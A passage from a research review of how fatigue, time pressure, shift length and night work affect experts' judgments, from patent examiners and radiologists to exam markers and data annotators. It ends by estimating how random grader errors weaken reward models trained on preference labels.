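Accuracy is measured in standard deviations of analysts' errors for that company. By this formula, the second forecast of the day is 0.05 standard deviations less accurate than the first, and the fifth is 0.11 less accurate than the first. When Hirshleifer and colleagues did not limit the comparison to forecasts by the same analyst on the same day, the coefficient was −0.225, more than three times as large. Most of the overall link between order and accuracy therefore comes from differences between analysts and between days.

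Analysts also took more shortcuts. The chance that they reissued their previous forecast rose from about 58% for the first forecast of the day to 64% for the second. Their later forecasts were also closer to the consensus of other analysts. Share prices reacted less to these later forecasts, which suggests that investors trusted them less.

It is hard to attribute all of this to fatigue. About two-thirds of the forecasts came from days on which the analyst issued only one, and the average was 1.3 per day. One earlier forecast is a light load, unless the work behind it was exhausting. Analysts also choose the order of their forecasts, and Hirshleifer and colleagues acknowledge that analysts may start with the companies they know best, which would make the early forecasts more accurate and more original without any fatigue. The companies that came first tended to be smaller than the rest and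 to have fewer analysts following them.

### Less time for each case

Even a well-rested expert can have too little time. The effect of time pressure is unusually easy to study at the US Patent and Trademark Office, which sets the number of hours an examiner should spend on an application. The hours depend on the technology and the examiner's pay grade. Each promotion cuts them by about 10% to 15%, so the most senior examiners get roughly half as long as junior ones for the same work.

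*Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2014) followed about 9,000 examiners through their promotions, using 1.4 million applications. Supervisors usually assign applications at random among examiners who handle the same technology, so a promoted examiner should not receive better inventions. The table shows the hours allowed for an application in artificial intelligence, one of the most complex fields. It also shows how the share of applications granted across all fields changed relative to the lowest grade in the study, adjusted for years of experience.

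| Pay grade | Hours allowed | Change in grant rate |
|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 45.1 | – |
| GS-9 | 39.5 | Up 1.2 points, possibly by chance |
| GS-11 | 35.1 | Up 1.6 points, possibly by chance |
| GS-12 | 31.6 | Up 3.2 points |
| GS-13 | 27.5 | Up 5.0 points |
| GS-13, can sign some decisions alone | 25.3 | Up 7.7 points |
| GS-14, can sign all decisions alone | 23.4 | Up 10.8 points |

Patent examiners granted 68% of applications overall. Frakes and Wasserman estimate that the grant rate rose by 9 to 19 percentage points from GS-7 to GS-14, depending on the adjustments.

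Haste should lead to approval because the law presumes that an application deserves a patent, and an examiner who cannot state a reason for refusal has to grant it. Finding a reason takes time, especially when the examiner must combine several earlier inventions to show that the new one would have been obvious. As their hours shrank, examiners made fewer refusals of this kind and searched less for earlier inventions.

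At the top two steps, promotion also lets examiners approve applications without a colleague's signature. This reduced supervision could explain some of the increase, but not the 5 points that came before those steps. The increase is unlikely to come from examiners growing more lax with age, because grant rates jumped at each promotion and then began to fall during the years an examiner spent at GS-14.

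The evidence that the additional patents were mistakes is less certain. Frakes and Wasserman show that owners were less likely to renew patents granted by examiners with less time, and that later patents cited those patents less often. But whenever an examiner becomes more lenient, the additional patents will be weaker than the average patent, even if the examiner was too strict before. The study shows convincingly that less time changes decisions, but to conclude that it makes them worse, we have to assume, as Frakes and Wasserman do, that examiners with enough time usually decide correctly.

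Evidence on time per case is much harder to interpret when nobody fixes the time in advance. Neprash, Mulcahy and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Primary Care Visit Length With Potentially Inappropriate Prescribing*, used electronic health records to compare short and long visits to American doctors. In shorter visits, doctors were more likely to prescribe antibiotics inappropriately and to prescribe risky combinations of opioids and sedatives, but no more likely to prescribe drugs that older people should usually avoid. A lack of time may lead doctors to prescribe, but a visit may also be short because the doctor decided at once to prescribe an antibiotic.

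Among the neuroradiologists in the matched comparison, errors were associated with longer reading times (odds ratio 1.18). Difficult scans take longer and are easier to get wrong, so this doesn't show that reading faster would reduce errors. The researchers measured reading time as the minutes since the previous report, so any interruptions would have counted as reading time.

### Longer shifts

Hanna and colleagues conclude that longer shifts are also associated with more errors, which peak after the tenth hour. According to Health Imaging, shifts with a major error lasted 8.97 hours on average, compared with 7.98 hours for shifts without one. This comparison has the same flaw as the volume comparison. If radiologists worked at a steady pace and never tired, the formula above would predict an average of about 8.85 hours for shifts with an error.

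The abstract by Hanna and colleagues instead puts errors at an average of 8.97 hours into the shift. That is hard to reconcile with an average shift of about eight hours, so Health Imaging's description is more plausible.

The study of trainee radiologists by Ruutiainen and colleagues is much smaller but more informative, because it counts the scans read in each part of the shift. The trainees worked 12-hour night shifts, and senior radiologists later checked their reports. Of 8,062 reports, 79 contained a major error. The major error rate was about 0.8% in the first ten hours and 1.9% in the last two. After adjustment for the type of scan and other factors, the odds of a major error were 1.94 times as high in the last two hours as in the first ten (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 3.21).

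The error rate was fairly flat for the first ten hours of the night shift and then jumped, though the jump is based on only 23 errors. If each hour of work raised the error rate a little, we would expect a steady climb. The last two hours of the shift also come at the end of a night awake, soon after the body clock's low point, and trainees may hurry to clear their lists before they leave.

The hospital then shortened night shifts from 12 hours to 10. According to *Reducing the Impact of Fatigue on Resident Major Discrepancy Rate* (Itri, Ruutiainen and Scanlon, 2011), the share of reports with a major error fell afterwards, from 1.0% in the first half of 2010 to 0.5% in the second half. For CT scans, it fell from 2.2% to 1.1%.

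Removing the two worst hours explains only part of this drop, since by itself it would lower the rate from 1.0% to about 0.8%. Trainees may also have paced themselves better on a shorter shift, but a new academic year began in July, so some of the people on call were different. There was no comparison group with unchanged shifts. The new rate also excludes mistakes made by whoever read the scans that arrived in the two hours the trainees no longer worked.

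Ibanez and Toffel (2020), in *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, found that food-safety inspectors recorded fewer violations as they carried out more inspections in a day, and also when an inspection was likely to keep them at work past their usual finishing time. Fatigue could explain the decline over the day, but inspectors don't have to be tired to want to finish on time, and documenting violations delays their journey home. A shorter shift would not remove that incentive, although avoiding long inspections at the end of the day would help.

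### Night work and lost sleep

Radiologists at the Mayo Clinic made more errors at night than by day, although the night work was less intense, which suggests that a heavy workload is not the only cause of fatigue at night. Radiology Business' *Radiologists make significantly more mistakes on the night shift* describes the study, in which 32 radiologists read 10,090 body CT scans between 2014 and 2018. Senior colleagues found errors in 2% of the scans read by day and 3% of those read at night. The rate rose from 2.5% in the first half of the night to 3.7% in the second half.

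These radiologists had finished their basic specialist training and had time to rest. According to Patient Safety Solutions' *The Off Hours Effect in Radiology* (2020), they had at least 11 hours off before each of these assignments and worked no more than five in a row before a break of at least 48 hours. The researchers suspect the radiologists' body clocks were out of step with their working hours. Patients who arrive at a hospital at 3:00 may also have injuries and illnesses that are harder to diagnose, and the researchers could not assign them to day and night at random.

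Other comparisons of day and night find much smaller differences or none. The review *Challenges of after-hours pediatric imaging* cites major error rates of 0.13% by day and 0.14% overnight for X-rays, ultrasound and CT. For MRI and CT scans of blood vessels, the rates were 0.15% and 0.23%. *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists* covers 8,338 emergency reports. Senior staff corrected 25.1% of those written by day and 21.9% of those written at night, a difference that could be due to chance. *Discrepancies between Radiology Specialists and Residents in Fracture Detection from Musculoskeletal Radiographs* also found no clear difference between morning, evening and night shifts, but it covered only 1,006 X-rays and could easily have missed a difference.

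None of these comparisons isolates the effect of lost sleep. A radiologist may sleep well before a night shift and still struggle at 5 a.m. because of the body clock, or sleep badly before a day shift. A better test is to change people's schedules and see whether they make fewer mistakes.

### The trials of doctors' hours

American hospitals traditionally kept trainee doctors on duty for 24 hours or more at a time. In *Effect of Reducing Interns' Work Hours on Serious Medical Errors in Intensive Care Units*, Landrigan and colleagues (2004) randomly assigned first-year doctors either to a schedule with frequent shifts of this length or to one with shorter shifts and fewer hours per week. Serious errors were substantially more common on the traditional schedule. Random assignment makes this stronger evidence than any comparison of day and night. However, the new schedule changed shift length,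 weekly hours and the amount of sleep all at once, so the trial cannot show how much each contributed.

Later trials gave less support for shorter shifts. iCOMPARE randomly assigned training programmes in internal medicine either to follow the standard limits on shift length or to set their own, with the same cap on average weekly hours. Patients in the programmes that set their own limits were not meaningfully more likely to die. But first-year doctors in those programmes slept about as much as the others, so the trial is weak evidence about what happens when doctors lose sleep. Deaths are also an insensitive measure of trainees' mistakes, since senior doctors and nurses catch many of them before patients are harmed.

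ROSTERS, a trial in children's intensive care units, compared schedules that included shifts of 24 hours or more with schedules that limited shifts to 16 hours. Trainees made serious errors more often on the shorter shifts, the opposite of what Landrigan had found in 2004. Each trainee also had more patients on the shorter shifts. After the researchers adjusted for the number of patients per doctor, the shorter shifts were no longer associated with more errors. The results varied considerably between hospitals.

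Shorter hours can mean a heavier workload. Suppose a unit has 40 patients and 12 trainees who each work 80 hours a week. Their 960 hours, spread over the 168 hours in a week, put an average of 5.7 trainees on duty at any time, each with 7 patients. If the hospital cuts their week to 64 hours and hires nobody, an average of 4.6 are on duty, each with almost 9 patients. If better sleep makes errors 20% less frequent but each additional patient makes them 10% more frequent, two more patients would leave the error rate at 0.8 × 1.1 × 1.1, or 97% of its old level, and a third would raise it above that level.

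Shorter shifts also mean more handovers. A patient who stays for a day is handed over at least once with 24-hour shifts and at least twice with 12-hour shifts. The doctor who takes over has not seen how the patient looked that morning and may not know which diagnoses a colleague has already ruled out. Ye and colleagues note that policymakers worry about both handovers and fitting the same work into fewer hours.

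These drawbacks could explain why hospitals did not see the clear improvement that laboratory research on tired doctors had led people to expect. Ruutiainen and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, write that limits on trainees' hours had not led to convincing gains for patients. Even limiting consecutive nights can have drawbacks. The same group titled a 2011 conference presentation *The Negative Impact of Limiting Consecutive Nights of Night Float*, where "night float" means a block of night shifts. One possible reason is that trainees who keep switching between days and nights never adapt to either.

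### Which factor has the firmest evidence?

The causal evidence that performance gets worse is strongest for lost sleep. Researchers have kept volunteers awake under controlled conditions and measured how much worse they performed, and the 2004 trial suggests that schedules which keep doctors awake for more than a day lead to serious errors in real hospitals. This evidence concerns severe sleep loss and night work, so it doesn't show how much worse an expert who slept an hour less than usual will perform the next morning.

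For ordinary working days, the evidence is strongest for time per case. The patent office used a fixed rule to change examiners' time per case when they were promoted, and their decisions changed at successive promotions. It is less clear whether those decisions became worse. The evidence for workload is the next strongest. The Singapore study recorded harm to patients but could not separate the effect of a busy doctor from that of a crowded department. The evidence for shift length alone is the weakest, because a longer shift nearly always brings more cases, a later hour or less sleep. When trials shortened shifts, the result depended on how many patients each doctor then had.

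## Do exam markers and data annotators drift?

Exam markers score one answer after another against written criteria. Data annotators do much the same when they label texts for training or testing computer models. Of the experts whose decisions researchers have followed over time, these two groups most resemble people who grade AI outputs.

Testing organizations worry about rater drift, which *Examining the Calibration Process for Raters of the GRE General Test* describes as changes in how raters interpret and use the scoring criteria. (The GRE is an American admissions test for graduate study.) A rater can drift over an afternoon or over several months, and the cause isn't necessarily fatigue.

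### Severity, consistency and accuracy

A marker's accuracy depends on their severity and their consistency. Severity is how far their scores fall below the right ones on average, and consistency is how little their errors vary from one answer to the next. *A Bayesian hierarchical latent trait model for estimating rater bias and reliability* calls these bias and reliability, and reports that they are the two effects researchers examine most often.

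Suppose four answers deserve 10, 12, 14 and 16 marks. A severe marker gives them 8, 10, 12 and 14, and an inconsistent marker gives them 12, 10, 16 and 14. Both markers are wrong by two marks every time, and both have an average squared error of 4:

average squared error = (average error)² + variance of the errors

For the severe marker, all of this comes from the first term. The answers are still in the right order, and adding two marks to each score would correct it. For the inconsistent marker, it all comes from the second term. The average score is exactly right, but no adjustment can correct the individual scores. Researchers who looked only at average scores would notice the severe marker and miss the inconsistent one.

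Language testers often estimate severity with a many-facet Rasch model, which treats each score as the result of several influences:

ln[P(score k) ÷ P(score k − 1)] = quality of the answer − difficulty of the task − severity of the rater − difficulty of step k

If an answer has an even chance of getting the higher of two neighbouring scores, a 0.5 rise in the rater's severity lowers that chance to 38%. Researchers can study drift by estimating each rater's severity separately for each week.

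However, the model compares raters with one another, so if all of them became stricter in the same week, that week's candidates could look weaker. To detect drift shared by all raters, researchers need some answers whose correct scores they already know.

### Shifts and sessions for raters of spoken English

In *A study on the impact of fatigue on human raters*, Ling, Mollaun and Xi (2014) examined scoring of the speaking section of the TOEFL, an English test for people who want to study abroad. Their 72 raters scored about 14,000 recordings, including 5,446 that already had a "true" score for comparison. The raters worked under four schedules that differed in shift length and session length.

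Accuracy was high overall. Raters with shorter shifts or shorter sessions were on average more accurate and consistent, and they got through more work. Raters who worked a six-hour shift divided into three two-hour sessions were the most accurate and consistent.

This evidence is better than that from most studies of experts at work because the researchers set the schedules themselves and compared scores with known answers, instead of inferring quality from a change in the average. But if they divided the raters equally, each schedule had only 18, so a few unusually good raters could affect which schedule came out best. The evidence that shorter shifts and sessions are generally better is more convincing than the evidence that one particular schedule is best.

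### Time away from scoring

Raters may also forget how to apply the criteria after a break of several days. Finn, Wendler and colleagues (2018) studied this in GRE essay raters in *Does the Time Between Scoring Sessions Impact Scoring Accuracy?* Results for GRE and TOEFL essays suggest that raters become less accurate the more days pass between sessions. This was true of both the practice essays they scored before a session and the essays with known scores mixed in with the candidates' work.

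Time off can therefore help or harm, depending on its length. An hour's rest should restore attention without much forgetting, while a rater who returns after two weeks is rested but out of practice. A comparison of raters at the start and end of a working week could show little change because the effects of fatigue and practice cancel out.

Evidence is inconsistent on whether markers become stricter over a whole marking period. *Interrogating the Construct of PRETCO-Oral*, a study of a Chinese test of spoken English, reports conflicting findings from earlier research that followed raters over time. In one of those earlier studies, by Lumley and McNamara, raters changed to different degrees over three rounds of scoring. If some raters become stricter and others more lenient, the average may stay the same while individual candidates' scores depend more on who marks them and when.

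### Thirty million university grades

University graders seem to become stricter as they work through a single pile of submissions. Many American universities collect coursework through Canvas, a system that by default shows graders submissions in alphabetical order of surname. For *30 Million Canvas Grading Records Reveal Widespread Sequential Bias*, Pei, Wang and Li (2023) obtained eight years of records from one large university. Their main analysis of grading order covers about 4.4 million submissions from graders who each marked between 5 and 60 for the same assignment, and it adjusts for students' previous grades, among other things.

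The table shows how scores differed from those of the first ten submissions in each grader's pile, in standard deviations of each assignment's scores.

| Position in the pile | All submissions | Without the last 10% to be handed in | Order unrelated to surname |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11th–20th | −0.05 | −0.04 | −0.06 |
| 21st–30th | −0.08 | −0.07 | −0.10 |
| 31st–40th | −0.11 | −0.09 | −0.12 |
| 41st–50th | −0.15 | −0.12 | −0.18 |
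| 51st–60th | −0.21 | −0.18 | −0.26 |

These scores kept falling until the end of the pile. Graders learning which mistakes to look for probably doesn't fully explain the decline, because that learning should happen mostly in the first few submissions.

Students who hand in work late often get lower marks, and graders may reach their work last. Late submission explains only a small part of the decline, as the second column shows. In the third column, graders moved around the list as they wished, an order that Pei and colleagues call "quasi-random" although nobody randomized it. A grader who put off the weakest submissions would produce the same decline without becoming any stricter.

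The researchers ordered submissions by the last time a grader changed the score, so a submission that the grader marked third and then reconsidered at the end counts as one of the last. If graders mostly go back to weak or confusing work, this ordering again creates a decline unrelated to fatigue.

Surnames avoid both problems because they don't depend on a grader's choices or second thoughts. If graders become stricter as they work, students with names late in the alphabet should do worse when graders follow alphabetical order than when they don't. *Keeping up with the Joneses?* (2024), an article from the University of Michigan's School of Information, reports that under alphabetical grading these students lost about 0.3 points out of 100, while students with surnames from A to E gained about 0.3. The pattern reversed for the roughly 5% of graders who worked from Z to A. That reversal is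 hard to explain unless the order itself affects the scores.

The surname data can also be used to check the size of the effect. Across all grading orders, 66% of submissions from students with surnames from A to E were among a grader's first ten, compared with 25% of those from U to Z. If position lowered scores as much as the first column of the table suggests, this difference would produce a gap of about 0.04 standard deviations between the two groups, and the gap should be larger, perhaps double, when graders strictly follow the alphabet. The measured gap was 0.033. So grading order seems to matter, but probably less than the direct comparison suggests.

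The text of the paper gives a surname effect of about 0.15 standard deviations for each group, but its regression table gives about 0.016. The smaller figure fits a difference of 0.3 points far better. If 0.3 points were 0.15 standard deviations, nearly all students would have scored within a few points of one another.

### Did the later grades get worse?

Pei and colleagues point out that a lower score could be the more accurate one. To measure grading quality, they searched students' messages for complaints about grades and requests for regrading. After they adjusted for the score, such messages were 0.32 percentage points more common for the 51st to 60th submissions than for the first ten. Graders' comments also became more negative and less polite than the scores alone would predict.

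Students know their own work and may spot a careless mark, but the way the researchers determined the grading order makes this result hard to trust. When a grader changes a score after a complaint, the time of the last change becomes later than the complaint. If the analysis counts such changes, complaints move submissions to the end of the order, and late positions will have more complaints even if the quality of grading stayed the same. The size of the increase is also suspicious. The spread of the data implies that only around one submission in a thousand led to a complaint, so a rise of 0.32 points would multiply the usual rate several times.

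The evidence that late grades were less accurate is much weaker than the evidence that they were lower. When graders worked in alphabetical order, students with surnames from A to E complained slightly less than when graders didn't. Students from P to T complained slightly more, but that difference was only borderline significant. There was no clear change for U to Z.

Pei and colleagues cite smaller studies that found no significant link between grading order and scores, but a small study could easily miss an effect of this size. As of 2024, the analysis of the Canvas records was still under review at a journal, and Pei told UMSI only that the researchers "kind of suspect" fatigue.

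### The influence of previous answers

The last few answers can also affect the next score. *Sequential Effects in Essay Ratings* found assimilation, in which a rater's recent scores pull the next one toward them. An average essay gets a higher score after several good ones than after several poor ones. Chen and colleagues found the opposite among asylum judges, who were less likely to grant a claim just after granting another.

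Raters differed in how strongly they assimilated. About half of that variation was linked to their experience, the average score they gave, and how often a third rater had to settle a disagreement over essays they had scored.

As with the asylum judges, assimilation can make individual decisions less accurate without making the average rise or fall over a session. Item order can also matter in paid online rating tasks. Pei and colleagues cite a crowdsourcing experiment by Wang and Pananjady in which the link between an item's position and its rating varied from item to item. An analysis of average ratings could miss such effects.

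### Three students and 3,565 tweets

When a label has no agreed right answer, researchers often measure quality by whether several annotators agree. Some agreement would happen by chance, so they usually report kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Several versions of kappa exist, and they differ in how they estimate chance agreement.

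In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) asked three native speakers of Setswana, a southern African language, all of them students, to label 3,565 Setswana tweets as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. After training on 65 tweets, the students labelled seven batches of 500 between March and May.

Kappa fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh, with the sharpest drop, from 0.82 to 0.64, between the fourth and fifth. This study's version of kappa assumes that all five labels are equally likely, so the expected agreement by chance is 20%. A kappa of 0.92 therefore means that two students gave the same label to about 94% of tweets, and a kappa of 0.60 means 68%.

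Most of the tweets were negative or neutral, which makes chance agreement more likely. With the mix of labels in the finished data set, chance agreement would be about 36%, and a more common version of kappa would have fallen from roughly 0.90 to 0.50.

How much accuracy fell depends on the kind of mistakes the students made. If each made mistakes independently and spread them evenly over the four wrong labels, the fall in agreement would mean that accuracy dropped from about 97% to 82%. But if all three misread the same ironic tweets as neutral, they could agree on almost every tweet and still be wrong about those. A single annotator could also cause the whole decline. If two of the students still agreed on 94% of tweets, and the third agreed with each of them on 55%, the average would fall to 68%.

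### Were the students tired?

Abdulmumin and colleagues looked for signs of "autopilot", in which an annotator gives the same label again and again without much thought. The average run of identical labels grew from 1.4–1.5 in the training batch to 1.7–1.9 in the last two batches. The trend was clear for two of the students and weaker for the third.

Most of that increase could come from one label becoming more common. If tweets arrive in random order, the expected length of a run is one divided by the chance that the next label is different. For a perfectly attentive annotator, this would be about 1.6 with the overall mix of labels, and about 1.8 if a batch were 55% neutral, 35% negative and 10% positive. Assimilation could also lengthen runs without any fatigue.

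Hurrying did not cause the drop in the students' reliability. The typical time between labels fell from about 20 seconds in training to under 9 seconds by the sixth batch, but most of this fall happened between the first and second batches, when agreement was stable. The students also spent about as long on tweets they agreed on as on tweets they disagreed on. Agreement barely depended on a tweet's length or on whether a language-identification program had ranked Setswana as the tweet's most likely language.

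The study lasted about ten weeks. The fifth batch coincided with university tests and coursework deadlines, and the seventh took a month. The students may have been busy or bored with the project, but agreement across batches doesn't show how they performed late in a session.

### Did the timing cause the disagreement?

Agreement was most strongly related to how much time passed between the first and last student's label for the same tweet.

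| Time between first and last label | Tweets | Kappa | Agreement between two students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than a minute | 901 | 0.98 | 98% |
| 1–60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 | 84% |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 | 84% |
| More than a day | 2,148 | 0.65 | 72% |

Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that people who label a tweet at about the same time have similar energy levels and a similar view of borderline cases. But the table combines all the batches, and the gaps grew during the project, from an average of less than a day in the first two batches to more than 20 days in the seventh. The students may have disagreed more in later batches for some other reason, so the long gaps may not have caused the low agreement.

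But the difference between batches cannot fully explain why the 901 tweets labelled within a minute reached a kappa of 0.98. These tweets must come from at least two batches, and no full batch seems to have had a kappa much above 0.92.

A gradual change in energy or judgment doesn't explain the figures well either. Agreement dropped from 98% to 84% once the gap exceeded a minute, then stayed the same for gaps of up to a day. People's standards are unlikely to change that much within an hour and then stop changing.

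A simpler explanation is that the students sometimes worked side by side. Three people who label the same tweet within the same minute, hundreds of times, are probably going through the list together. The software hid their labels from one another, but they could still have discussed difficult tweets. Nobody has shown that they did, and comparing short and long gaps within the same batch would be a useful first test.

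If the students worked together on the first batches, their agreement on those batches was inflated. Suppose they labelled two-thirds of the first batch together, with a kappa of 0.98, and the rest separately, with a kappa of 0.80. The kappa for the whole batch would be 0.92, and it would fall to 0.80 once they stopped working together, even if none of them became less careful. Only the further fall to 0.60 would need another cause, such as fading interest or standards that drifted apart over the weeks.

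Having annotators work at the same time could therefore raise their agreement without making their labels more accurate. It might even make the labels less accurate, because mistakes are harder to detect when annotators all make the same ones than when they err independently.

### One expert who disagreed with herself

A person may label the same text differently on a second reading even if they aren't tired. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, Shvets (2026) studied one expert who divided three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each segment one of seven labels, such as "disruption" or "return". The expert read each myth three times, with five weeks to ten months between readings.

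The expert placed the boundaries between segments fairly consistently, with a kappa of 0.47 to 0.73, depending on the myth. The expert was less consistent in labelling the segments, with a kappa of only 0.17 to 0.29, despite having designed the labelling scheme. In two of the myths, the readings often went through similar stages but began them one step earlier or later.

This study shows why research on fatigue needs a baseline, although it did not examine fatigue itself. Suppose a grader scores the same answers in the morning and again in the evening, and 20% of the scores change. If 15% also change when she scores them on two different mornings, the time of day can account for only about 5 percentage points. We can learn little from one reader of ancient myths about how often other annotators change their minds. Interpreting a myth also leaves more room for a change of mind than checking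 whether an answer contains a factual error.

### Do annotators tire within an hour?

Annotators often improve at first. Räbiger, Saygın and Spiliopoulou (2018), in *How Does Tweet Difficulty Affect Labeling Performance of Annotators?*, cite crowdsourcing studies in which workers' labels became more reliable toward the end of a session. Annotators also speed up quickly at first and then settle into a steady pace. But Abdulmumin and colleagues cite crowdsourcing research as evidence that performance gets worse over long sessions. Both could be right if annotators learn quickly and tire slowly, because a short session would then end before the decline began.

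Räbiger and colleagues studied 44 students who labelled tweets about a 2016 American presidential debate. They compared an early phase of the work with an equally long later phase and left out everything after that to avoid fatigue effects. Leaving out the later labels makes sense for a study of learning, but it removes the data that would show when annotators begin to tire.

Henley and Piorkowski (2024), in *Supporting Annotators with Affordances for Efficiently Labeling Conversational Data*, appear to offer a more definite answer, concluding that annotators begin to show signs of fatigue after an hour. Their task was unusually close to grading AI outputs. Ten employees of a large technology company read conversations between customers and a chatbot and made judgments such as whether each message was relevant.

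The experiment gives little support for that claim. It compared a new labelling tool with a spreadsheet, and each participant labelled for two 25-minute periods, so nobody annotated for an hour. The whole appointment lasted about 75 minutes, including training, questionnaires and an interview. The researchers did not measure fatigue or check the labels against correct answers. All ten participants completed more labels in the second period than in the first, which suggests they were still learning.

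None of these studies measured how the accuracy of professional graders of AI outputs changes over a shift. The experiment by Ling and colleagues is the closest substitute, because its raters scored recordings for hours and the researchers could compare many of the scores with known answers. But judging a learner's spoken English may tire people at a different rate from searching a long, fluent AI answer for one false statement, which is more like reading a mammogram.

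## What would grader fatigue do to a trained AI model?

Developers use people's grades of AI outputs to train their models, so a grader's mistake can affect answers that the grader never sees. If tired graders make random mistakes, training mostly becomes less efficient, but if their mistakes consistently favour one kind of answer, the model can learn the wrong thing.

### How experts grade AI outputs

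In a pairwise comparison, a grader reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one. In *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025), professional annotators who made a simple choice between two answers took about 45 seconds per pair. Longer texts take more time. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), annotators compared 60 pairs of 500-word stories on six qualities, and their individual median times ranged from 108 to 418 seconds per pair.

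Comparing professional work takes far longer. For *GDPval*, OpenAI's test of how well models do tasks from 44 occupations, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) gave experts in each occupation a request, its reference files and two or more unlabelled pieces of work. They asked the experts to rank the pieces and justify their choices. An expert's first review of a task took 109 minutes on average. For the main results, each model attempted 220 tasks three times, and three experts graded each attempt. That makes 1,980 comparisons per model, which would take one person roughly a year at an hour each.

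Other experts write rubrics, which list the criteria a good answer must meet. A person or another AI model can then check answers against the list. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 physicians in 60 countries helped develop HealthBench, a test of 5,000 health conversations with rubrics written by physicians. If a tired physician forgets a criterion, the omission affects every answer later scored with that rubric.

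| Work | Time per item | Items in eight hours |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two answers | 45 seconds | About 640 |
| Comparing two 500-word stories | 2 to 7 minutes | About 70 to 270 |
| Comparing professional work for GDPval | 109 minutes at first review | About 4 |
| Writing a request, an ideal answer and a rubric | Several hours | A few at most |

A grader who makes hundreds of choices a day works much like a mammogram reader. An expert who compares four pieces of work a day makes too few decisions to tire from the number alone, but may still tire from hours of concentration.

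Mercor, a company that supplies experts to AI developers, pays by the hour. *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, from the Swedish business news site Dagens PS, cites Mercor's figures that its experts earn an average of $111 an hour and doctors are offered up to $250, while the average AI trainer across the industry earns $31. According to Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*, Mercor requires contractors to install time-tracking software, partly to stop them from using AI to critique the AI. Graders paid by the hour have little reason to rush, unlike those paid per item, but they have a reason to keep working when they are tired.

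Some graders are probably tired before they start. bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) reports that the workforce includes people who do this work outside their full-time jobs. Others cannot predict when work will come. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a feature on a Chinese news site, describes Katya (a pseudonym), a writer whose first Mercor project stopped without warning after two days. The next offer came on a Sunday evening, and training began 45 minutes after she signed the contract. Afraid of losing this job too, she accepted and graded chatbot conversations until she had to sleep.

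### From grades to rewards

A reward model is a program that scores answers. Developers adjust it until the answers that graders preferred score higher than the ones they rejected, then train the AI model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

Reward models usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which links the scores r of two answers to the chance that a grader prefers one of them:

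P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x))

If graders are evenly split, the gap between the scores is zero. If 80% prefer A, the gap is ln(0.8 ÷ 0.2), or 1.39.

### Random errors

Suppose tired graders record the wrong choice at a rate of ε, whichever answer is better. A true preference of 80% then appears in the data as 0.8 × (1 − ε) + 0.2 × ε.

| | No errors | 5% errors | 15% errors |
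|---|---|---|---|
| Share of labels that favour A | 80% | 77% | 71% |
| Learned gap in reward | 1.39 | 1.21 | 0.90 |
| Reduction in the gap | – | 13% | 35% |
| Labels needed, relative to no errors | 1 | 1.2 | 2.0 |

The last row follows from the preference's margin over an even split. Errors multiply that margin by 1 − 2ε. Precision improves only with the square root of the number of labels, so a developer needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels as it would without errors to detect the smaller margin equally well. If the error rate rises from 5% to 15%, the number of labels needed rises by about two-thirds.

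These error rates are plausible, but estimates vary widely. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 5% to 20% as the usual range, while *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites 20% to 40%. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used software to flag suspicious labels in five public data sets, and the share flagged ranged from 1.4% to 48%. A suspicious label isn't necessarily wrong, because people can reasonably prefer different answers. Pan and colleagues name fatigue as one cause of bad labels but did not measure how much it contributed.

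If most graders would choose A without errors, most labels will still favour A as long as the random error rate is below 50%, and enough data will reveal that preference. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, prove a version of this result for training on comparisons. Random errors do almost no harm when good and bad answers are easy to tell apart and there are enough examples, but the number of examples needed rises sharply when the answers are hard to tell apart.

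But errors shrink large gaps in reward by a greater proportion than small ones. If graders make errors 15% of the time, the gap shrinks by 30% when their true preference for one answer is 55%, and by 63% when it is 99%. Training then penalizes a dangerous mistake less, relative to a slight awkwardness, than the graders' true preferences would imply.

Experiments with deliberately reversed labels show that wrong labels make the trained model worse. Wang and colleagues reversed 20% or 40% of the labels in two public data sets, one of helpful conversations and one of summaries, and trained reward models on the results. Each reward model then chose the best of 20 answers from a small language model, and GPT-5 compared that choice with the language model's ordinary answer. Averaged over two language models and both data sets, the chosen answer won 76% of the time with the original labels, 72%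 with 20% reversed and 61.5% with 40% reversed.

Developers can also skip the reward model and train a language model directly on the comparisons. In the same experiments, the win rate of models trained this way fell from 77% to 70% and then to 60%. The original labels already contained errors, so these results show the effect of adding more errors.

Wang and colleagues also tested a training method that corrects for random errors, and it recovered part of the loss. In one test with 40% of labels reversed, it raised the win rate from 69% to 77.5%. Such methods are designed for errors that don't favour one kind of answer, so they would not remove a bias towards long or confident answers that graders share.

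A developer might not notice the damage. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wenbin Wu (2026) swapped labels at random. The average gap in score between preferred and rejected answers halved when 16% of labels were swapped for one reward model and 33% for a larger one. The Bradley–Terry calculation gives a similar error rate, 22%, for halving the gap of an 80% preference. Yet with 10% of labels swapped, the share of pairs that the reward model ranked correctly fell by only 0.9 percentage points. Ranking accuracy is a common test of a reward model, but it counts a pair as correct however small the gap.

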